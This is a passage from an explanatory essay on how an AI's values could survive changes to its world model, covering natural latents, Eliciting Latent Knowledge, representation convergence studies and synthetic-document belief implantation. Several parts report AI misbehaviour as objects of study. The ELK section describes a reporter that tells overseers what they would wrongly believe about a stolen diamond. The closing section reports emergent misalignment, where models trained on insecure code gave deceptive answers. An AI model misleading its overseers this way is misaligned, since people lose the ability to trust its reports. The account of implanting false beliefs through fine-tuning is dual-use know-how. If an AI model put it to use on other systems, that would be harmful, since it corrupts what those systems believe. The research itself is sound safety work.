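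Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They would probably miss a mass killing in a remote country. If a few pictures showed news reports of mass graves, the AI might learn only that people want killings kept out of the news. If it asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the effects with their own models, and a medieval farmer's model, for example, didn't include genetic engineering.

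Some latent variables seem to correspond to something in the world. For example, examining one tree gives information about other trees, so an alien with a very different world model could discover the same pattern. A value that refers to such a pattern should still refer to something in any good model, and Wentworth has since looked for conditions that guarantee this.

### Two agents with the same predictions

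The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the worry that two theories can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between such theories is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice and Bob could be a person and an AI, or a single AI before and after it adopts a new theory.

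Take a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of gas that are some distance apart. A latent variable Λ mediates between the chunks if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ is redundant if either chunk alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is both mediating and redundant. Temperature is very nearly a natural latent, because Alice can estimate it precisely from either chunk, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one chunk from how they move in the other.

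A simplified version makes the conditions exact. Suppose each chunk has four possible arrangements, a and b when the gas is cold and c and d when it is hot. The two chunks always have the same temperature, but their arrangements are otherwise unrelated. Alice's latent is "cold or hot", while Bob's is the full arrangement of the left chunk, which also explains everything the chunks have in common. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, since a and b mean cold and c and d mean hot.

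Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. In the exact case, the chunks are independent given Bob's latent, so the temperatures computed from the left and right chunks are independent too. But these two temperatures are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines the temperature. If Alice's utility function depends only on temperature, she can apply it in Bob's ontology by first computing the temperature from his latent, and this rebinding cannot fail for lack of information.

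They also prove the converse. If Alice's latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he chooses, then hers must be natural. Bob can use either the left chunk or the right chunk alone as his latent, because each trivially accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each chunk separately, which is the redundancy condition. In the miniature gas, suppose Alice cared about the left chunk's exact arrangement. If Bob tracked only hot and cold, he could not distinguish c from d, so her value could not be translated into his terms.

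When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit. The same holds for discarded theories. A physicist in 1800 could have described each chunk of a single gas in a container by its concentration of caloric. That concentration meets the conditions about as well as temperature does, so it must correspond to temperature in the molecular theory. The theorem doesn't guarantee that caloric itself corresponds to anything, so someone who had wanted caloric for its own sake would still have to decide what to want instead.

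### How much approximation costs

Outside miniature examples, latents usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X. It is 0 if X settles Y and 1 if Y is still like the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error ε_red is a limit on the uncertainty about a latent that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error ε_med is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used in the corridor. With two observables, the theorem becomes

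H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In one example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, starting with the assumption that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One latent is the exact bias, and the other is the median of the first batch, which only shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly, since the batches are independent given the bias. The median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch sometimes has a different median. A different median is likely only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Averaged over all possible coins, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

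The true figure is smaller because, once Carol knows the bias, the second batch gives her no more information about the first. H(median | bias) therefore equals H(median | bias, second batch), which cannot exceed 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits. Someone who knew the exact bias would guess the median wrong about 1.3% of the time.

An average like this gives less assurance about a value than it seems to. It weights cases by how often they normally occur, but a capable agent searching for an extreme outcome could steer into the few cases where the translation fails.

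### Where the old theory was wrong

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else. The physicist of 1800 and his successors therefore need only agree about the gas in the container. But scientists usually abandon a theory because it made a bad prediction. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat without limit, although the caloric theory implied that a piece of metal contained a limited amount of caloric. The theorem gives no guarantee for a latent that has to explain the cannon's heat. It also doesn't cover de Blanc's agent walking the length of its corridor, because the old and new models predict different numbers of steps.

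Two agents can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell show with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects almost no correlation between input and output. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, and the agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

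Several readers doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a clever experiment could decide between two theories of the brain and change how researchers divide it into parts, so a little evidence should be able to change an ontology. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of latents for each hypothesis about the channel and assign each hypothesis a probability. Both points seem right, but even if they are, an AI's natural latents could change completely after it reads one paper, and an ontological crisis is this kind of event.

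Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this by constructing a different latent, resampling each variable from its distribution given the others. Alice's and Bob's new latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. This approach also gives a general bound, but it is loose and grows with the number of variables. Another result is that if a latent for a mixture of hypotheses remains approximately natural when the weights on the hypotheses change, it is approximately natural under each hypothesis separately. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the 2025 theorem still lacks this kind of robustness, and they mention one way around the problem, a version based on the same prior over all programs that AIXI uses.

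### When no natural latent exists

Suppose the room with the stove has a thermometer at each end, and each shows only "warm" or "cold". If they always agree, their shared reading is an exact natural latent, but if they disagree 1% of the time, no exact natural latent exists. Every combination of readings now sometimes occurs, so any quantity that can always be worked out from either thermometer alone would have to be constant, and a constant cannot explain why the readings usually match.

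*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this with older work in information theory. Gács and Körner measured the most shared information that can be recovered from either of two variables alone. Wyner measured the least information that a mediating variable must contain. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal. For two thermometers that always agree and show each of two readings half the time, both measures are 1 bit. If the thermometers disagree 1% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure drops to 0, while Wyner's is still about 0.99. The measures differ for most probability distributions, and a sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), concludes that the whole framework depends on approximation.

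The result still holds approximately for the thermometers. If Alice uses the left thermometer's reading as her latent, the right one leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, and by the argument used for the coin, any exact mediator leaves at most that much. If the thermometers disagreed 11% of the time, the limit would be 0.5 bits, half the information in the reading. How widely the theory applies therefore depends on how accurately the things people value can be determined from separate parts of the world.

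Nobody has measured this for most human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that the standard examples are gases, dogs and biased coins, and rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It plans to try monogamy and consciousness. A reader proposed honesty, and asked why poisoned bait that deceives ants doesn't count as dishonest. If the reason is that people don't communicate with ants, a far more intelligent AI might exempt its dealings with people from honesty for the same reason. Another reader suspected that even "chair" is a different kind of concept from "dog", because chairs have little in common except that a person can sit on them.

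Some critics also object to the main example. Physicists have to choose which details to ignore when they derive temperature from molecules, and the critics think different observers could choose differently. The theorem doesn't remove that choice, since it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. This is a mild assumption for a gas in a container, but it is harder to say what the corresponding parts would be for loyalty.

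The broader hypothesis has drawn more criticism than the theorem. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gives proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results but criticizes the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth accepted part of this criticism, including that he had been too quick to assume that what distant parts of a system share is usually a short summary. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis. The dispute is hard to settle because people mean different things by the hypothesis. One critic, told that the existence of systems with different abstractions did not refute it, reasonably asked what would refute it.

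In these debates, the claim that good summaries of the world exist is separate from the claim that there is only one good set of them. People in ancient cultures that lacked a concept of zero had brains like ours, which is some evidence against the second claim, and an AI might likewise discover useful concepts that people lack. Similarities between separately trained networks are some evidence for the second claim.

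A concept is also less likely to be natural if it depends on the history of the people who use it. A visitor from another planet would form much the same concept of a tree as we do, but the human idea of justice may owe a lot to evolved social instincts. However, people with ideas about justice write laws and start revolutions, so anyone who wants to predict the world has to represent those ideas. An AI trained on human text will surely represent them too, but it could do so without caring about justice.

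### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

A translation can exist without anyone being able to find it, because conditional entropy measures information and not the amount of computation needed to extract it. If Bob's latent were an encrypted record of the temperature, it would still determine the temperature, but computing the temperature without the key might take longer than the age of the universe. Even finding the translation wouldn't connect it to a value, as with the frozen read-out in the rotated room example.

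In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of finding such a translation by training, and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a plan and some early camera footage and predicts the later footage. Some plans end with footage of a diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. A good predictor may well represent this difference even if the footage looks identical.

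Developers then train a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal states as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents, or to predict what a person who saw the footage would believe.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Translating reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief |
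|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen | Empty stand | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture left behind | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters fit them perfectly, just as several read-outs fitted the warm rooms. Labels from people fooled by the picture would favour the wrong reporter, which is the problem Wentworth saw in Turner's story. Preferring simple reporters may not help, because the translation could be long and complicated if the predictor's ontology is very unlike the human one, while the predictor may already have a model of human belief.

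Natural latents help with one part of this. If the presence of the diamond is a natural latent over things that people and the predictor foresee equally well, and the predictor's latents mediate between those things, then a translating reporter exists. Training might still find the other reporter instead. A comment in the online discussion of natural latents describes how the theorem could be used if training did find the translating reporter. People and an AI would start with the same predictions about some future observations, the AI would make the observations, and people would then infer the variable they care about from the AI's latents without seeing the observations. The commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Whether a diamond is behind the picture is one of them.

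### Do borderline cases have a true answer?

In the table, every question about the diamond has a yes or no answer. But the answer would be unclear if the AI ground the diamond to dust and left the dust in the vault, or took it apart atom by atom and put it back together. ELK excludes such cases, though according to one response, a real solution could not.

The argument concerns automated ontology identification, which has two modest requirements. The method is given a predictor that computes something useful, along with correct answers for an easy set of cases. It must produce a reporter that never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and that outputs yes for at least one case outside the easy set. Developers could add every such case to the easy set, train another predictor and repeat. Errors would never accumulate because each yes is correct. If the developers can always find another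 suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it has answered every case. A guarantee about one new case would thus lead towards a guarantee about all of them, although the argument doesn't prove that the process would ever answer every case.

Its proponents find this suspicious because they think how an old concept applies to a strange case depends on what people want the concept for, yet the easy answers contained no information about anyone's values. They give the example of an AI surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs all look normal, but it starves because its molecules have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. A reporter trained by someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would need to treat the two cases differently.

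Critics replied that the reporter could answer "ambiguous". An AI choosing a plan could then look for one that keeps the diamond clearly safe and ignore the strange cases, much as Turner's robot could make ordinary diamonds and leave carbon-14 alone. They added that many cases are unambiguous but too complicated for people to judge, and that these are ELK's main concern. Critics also objected that the argument starts with questions that have definite answers, then applies its conclusion to questions that may not. The proponents answered that to say "ambiguous" in the right cases, a reporter must already have learned a lot about human values, since people revise a concept when it stops serving their purposes.

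The critics are right for many practical purposes, because a reporter can be cautious without knowing exactly where a concept becomes unclear. The dog is also a weaker example than it seems, because the case has a clear answer. Its owner would call the operation a disaster as soon as she learned that the dog could not eat, so the reporter only needs to predict the dog's future and include it in the judgment. Grinding up the diamond is different, because the owner could know where every grain of dust was and still have to decide whether she had kept her diamond.

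## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

The natural latent theorems give conditions under which two agents' concepts must correspond, but they don't establish whether trained networks meet those conditions. Researchers can investigate this by giving separately trained networks the same inputs and comparing their internal representations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

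*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things; in the hypothesis, the shadows are images and text.

Two networks' raw numbers can't be compared directly, since each network has its own encoding and often its own number of dimensions. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network places close together. For each item i, they listed its k nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and measured the overlap:

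score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2. In one network, the nearest neighbours of a photo of a Labrador are a retriever and a wolf. In the other, they are a retriever and a cat, so the overlap for this photo is 0.5. Rotating a representation, as in the example of the warm and bright rooms, leaves the score unchanged because every item keeps its neighbours.

They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k set to 10. Models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks also had more similar representations. Then they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and only the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear.

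The highest score in the paper's discussion of this trend was 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours were the same. Two unrelated representations would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The agreement was therefore well above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

They also gave an idealized argument for convergence. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. Some common training methods make the similarity of two items approach

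log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If stoves and warm rooms each appear in 5% of scenes and appear together in 2%, the ratio is 0.02/0.0025 = 8, and the similarity is about 2.1. A network trained on images and a network trained on captions would both arrive at this number, because the events behind the images and the captions are the same. The argument fails when the image and the caption carry different information. No caption fully conveys a solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that a reviewer of the paper supplied.

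### Re-tests with shuffled captions and larger collections

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why a larger network can seem more similar to other networks than it is. First, some measures compare the whole table of similarities between items, and these give even unrelated representations a score above zero if the representations have many dimensions and the sample is small. Second, researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. A network with 32 layers and another with 24 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 scores will tend to be high even if no layers correspond.

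Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images, and redoing the whole calculation each time, including the choice of the best layers. The corrected score is zero unless the real score exceeds a threshold that shuffled data rarely reach. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction removed much of the trend from the measures that use the whole table. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one of these measures, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout.

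*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about the overall layout. The researchers connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two representations shared. This score also rose with model size, and it closely followed neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. But the shortest set always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the links. It isn't surprising that the two scores rise together, so the result is weaker evidence for a shared overall layout than it looks.

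Both research groups agree about distances. You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if its length differed between the two networks. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts the weight to about 0.39, the scores fell to 35–39% of their earlier level. A stricter test inevitably lowers scores somewhat, but the tendency for agreement to increase with model size also weakened. This matters for values that depend on amounts. An agent deciding whether a slightly warmer room is worth a risk needs to know how much warmer it is, and two networks could match perfectly on which rooms are alike but differ on the size of that gap.

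A more serious problem is that 1,024 items are very few. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photo of a car may be the only other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same model of car. Overlap remained much higher in the large collections, between 0.35 and 0.62, for pairs of networks that worked with the same kind of data.

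When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between images and text stayed stable at every size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment was measuring agreement about broad categories. A value that depends only on the category would probably survive a translation at this level. For example, someone who wanted any car would be content with either network's neighbours, even if the two lists had no car in common, but a collector who wanted one particular model of car would not.

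However, results from Koepke and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that image and text models disagree only within categories. They correlated the two models' lists of distances for photographs from a standard set of labelled categories. Over all the photographs, the agreement between images and text was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within single categories, it was higher, at 77–85%. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

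It is also in dispute whether more capable language models agree more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the recent ones did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, at least when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of the captions made a large difference. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.26 on one set of short captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

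With good captions, the scores between images and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues again used samples of 1,024, so their results concern coarse agreement and are compatible with those of Koepke's group.

Researchers still interpret this evidence differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that part of the similarity may be spurious correlation. Most of the work so far concerns images and text, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines the question for networks that predict the results of actions,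 the kind of model Dreamer uses.

When an AI's own world model changes, its sensors usually stay the same, so the comparisons between networks trained on the same kind of data are more relevant. They are also more encouraging. But people and an AI trained on text learn from different kinds of data, so the gap between networks trained on images and those trained on text may be a better guide to how far their concepts differ.

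### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks organize text in the same way, it should be possible to translate one's representations into the other's without knowing which ones match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). For each pair of models, they embedded a million short passages with one model and a million different passages with the other, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

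Their translator converts embeddings from either model into a common space and from there into either model's format. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The translator must also recover the original embedding after translating it into the other model's format and back, and keep the embeddings of similar passages similar. Removing any one of these requirements reduced the share of exact matches for one pair of models from 91% to 0.

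Like de Blanc's method for the corridor, this matches two models by structure alone. The table gives the results for four pairs. A match is exact if the translation is closer to the correct passage's embedding than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. The cosine is 1 if the translation points in exactly the same direction as the correct embedding.

| Translation | Cosine, familiar text | Exact matches, familiar text | Cosine, medical records | Exact matches, medical records |
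|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 0.89 | 100% | 0.85 | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 0.87 | 93% | 0.84 | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |

The results on familiar text are impressive because they show that the shared structure is rich enough to identify individual passages, not just broad categories. They are especially impressive for pairs like GTR and GTE, which started from different base models. GTE and Stella both started from BERT, and their embeddings matched on familiar text even without translation.

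The medical records are a better test of how well a translation generalizes, because the translator had seen almost none of their vocabulary. From GTR to E5, the average cosine barely changed, but nearly all the exact matches disappeared. The translations were still in the right region of the embedding space but no longer distinguished one patient from another. The average cosine was a poor indicator for this pair even on familiar text, where a simpler method also averaged 0.83 but found almost no correct matches. Jha and colleagues emphasize that the translated records kept some useful information, such as which diseases a record mentions. That is true for many pairs, but a value translated this way could look sound on average and still be attached to the wrong patient.

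### One network at different stages of training

Two networks that never exchange anything are an indirect model of an ontological crisis. A closer one is a single network whose concepts change as it learns. To follow those concepts, researchers need a way to find them among the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to write each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

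x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction in the representation, called a feature; fᵢ is how strongly the input activates that feature; and b is a constant. For any one input, most of the fᵢ are zero. In a good dictionary, many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a kind of word.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains why it is unreliable to compare an early and a late version of a network by training an autoencoder on each and counting the features that match. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features. If two autoencoders trained on the same, unchanged network shared only 70% of their features, this method would count 30% of the network's concepts as lost when none had been.

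A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for all the versions at once. Each feature keeps its identity but has a separate direction for each version t:

xₜ ≈ bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢₜ

The method would then distinguish several kinds of change in a world model. If the direction for "warm" turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, only the encoding has changed. A feature whose length grows from zero is a new concept, and one whose length shrinks to zero, as a feature for caloric might, is a concept the model no longer uses. The method is probably less reliable when a concept slowly comes to cover different cases, because that change might appear as one feature shrinking while a similar one grows.

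*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout pretraining. It compared copies of a model with about a billion weights after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of text. One feature responds to the letters "ans" at the end of words such as "vans". Its relative effects on the model's output at the three stages were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. Another feature responds to singular nouns for a woman. Its relative effects were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so it mattered early, faded, and became important again.

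The most direct way to measure how a learned ontology changes would be to calculate the overall share of features that persist, appear or vanish, but these two examples show that the result would depend heavily on the cut-off. The paper lists the "ans" feature as shared by the first two versions and the "woman" feature as shared by the first and the last. Both would count as present throughout with a cut-off of 0.05, but with a cut-off of 0.2, the "ans" feature vanishes and the "woman" feature vanishes and then returns. When the versions were further apart in training, the crosscoders also had more features that never activated and reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

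Researchers can use the same technique for model diffing, which means comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. This would complement testing old probes on updated models, but neither method shows whether a value is still attached to a concept.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. If chess had only one good set of concepts, AlphaZero and the best human players should have found the same ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. The researchers looked for them in both the neural network and the program's search through possible moves, so that a concept could explain a whole sequence of moves. They also tested whether another AI that lacked a concept could learn it.

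Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again on new positions. They chose AlphaZero's continuation more often after studying its moves. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue an attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The researchers suspect that people learn early which concepts belong to which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero has no such habits.

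The study had only four players, and they may have come to agree with AlphaZero more often without understanding its reasons. It also selected for concepts that another AI could learn, which made it more likely that people could learn them, so the result provides little evidence about the concepts that were rejected. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that capable learners in the same environment all end up with the same concepts. It is also evidence that a learner can sometimes acquire a concept it lacks, since the players picked up something of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples.

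For values, this case is easier than most because the grandmasters already wanted to win, and the rules of chess define winning the same way for them and for AlphaZero. The new concepts gave them better ways to win. If AlphaZero had found a new concept of what counts as winning, the players could not have decided whether to adopt it by studying example positions, however many they saw.

### Averages, shared data and boundaries

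All the similarity scores are averages over fairly ordinary inputs, so they have the same weakness as the average error in the natural latent theorem. Suppose two networks score 1,000 rooms for warmth. Both give a 1 to 495 rooms with a lit stove and a 0 to 495 unheated rooms. They disagree only about the other ten, which have infrared panels and which one network scores 0.9 and the other 0.1. The correlation between their scores is still 0.99, but an agent looking for the cheapest warm room might well choose a room with a panel every time.

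Values may therefore depend more on a concept's boundary than on its centre. Unlike Turner's diamond-seeking robot, a hospital system can't avoid borderline cases, so the medical records in Jha's study are a more relevant test for it than the familiar questions.

Networks may also agree because they share training data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and vision models learn from photographs of what people thought worth photographing. Two networks could agree about dogs because dogs are a natural category, or because people sort animals that way in the text both networks learned from. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do. The explanation hardly matters for everyday purposes, but it matters a great deal if an AI later learns mainly from its own experiments. The AI might then lose a concept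 it had copied from people, but would probably keep one that reflects the structure of the world.

These experiments use photographs, captions, search questions, medical records and chess positions, and none tests moral or social concepts in particular. The "woman" feature in Pythia tracks a kind of noun, which is much less than a concept of what a woman is. Comparing images with captions is also a poor way to study loyalty, which has no typical appearance. The closest evidence is that the reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked love and freedom differently, although both base models must have represented the two ideas well enough to write about them.

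Comparing language models with each other would be a better approach. Researchers could write several thousand descriptions of promises, including broken, coerced and forgotten ones, and measure whether two models place the same cases close together. They would need to report the borderline cases separately, since the ordinary ones would dominate the average. Even perfect agreement could be due to shared training data, because both models would have been trained on much the same arguments about promises. It would also show only that the models group the cases in the same way. Two people can agree that a coerced promise is very like a forgotten one and still disagree about whether either should be kept.

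## Language models given new beliefs: do their values follow?

Comparing networks shows how much their concepts agree. A more direct way to study ontological change would be to give one language model a new belief and see whether its valuations change to match.

A value that carries over to new beliefs should lead to new verdicts when the relevant facts are new. Suppose a cook thinks that lobsters feel nothing and boils them alive. A biologist convinces her that they feel pain, and she starts stunning them first. Her verdict on boiling has changed, though she still holds the same underlying value, that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly. In an expected-utility agent, the new belief would change the probabilities but not the utilities.

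### Implanting a belief

Anthropic researchers introduced the main technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, in 2025. They start with several paragraphs describing a world in which some claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that take the claim for granted. The researchers then fine-tune the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents don't show the model answering users' questions, so if it later tells a user to set the oven to 450°F, it has generalized from the documents.

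Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. (Without the web pages and a special tag on the synthetic documents, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.)

One group of tests checked whether the belief carried over to related tasks. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another group challenged the belief. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also let a reasoning model think for up to about 1,200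 tokens, and it recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

Lastly, they looked inside a smaller model in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They trained linear probes to separate truth from falsehood and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Belief under challenge | Did the probe detect the falsehood? |
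|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Usually |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Usually |

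A probe that detects a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference.

The scoring also slightly overstates the method's success. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If 40 answers out of 100 fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the true one and 50 were ambiguous, the score would be 40 out of 50, or 80%.

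Stating the claim in the prompt worked well in practical tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents paired with prompts that state the facts. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the beliefs in longer arguments.

Even a belief implanted with documents can be present in one context and absent in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp, easily checked beliefs. This is close to shard theory's account of values.

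### Ripple effects

Older methods tried to change one fact at a time, often by editing particular weights. If a model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also change its answer about which country a visitor has to fly to. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called these further updates ripple effects, introduced a benchmark for them, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them.

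Slocum and colleagues found much the same with AlphaEdit, a recent method of this kind. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Synthetic documents do better partly because whoever writes them works out some of the consequences in advance. For example, the description of the imagined world can specify, before training starts, whether a year on Earth would be a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

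But training a model on documents that state a new belief doesn't always change the right related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tested whether a claim such as the discovery of a new planet would also raise a model's confidence that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. A model with 3 billion weights changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept the control beliefs but didn't always update the related ones. If the same errors affected values, the first could make a model care about things that don't warrant it, and the second could leave its old judgment unchanged when the new belief should change it.

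Political views show a similar pattern. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of this training faded as questions became less related to the conversations, but it still appeared in a practical task that measured gender bias.

### Narrow training and broad character

Narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, as with the harmful advice mentioned earlier. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, mostly disappeared when the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The difference must therefore come from what the code implied about its writer.

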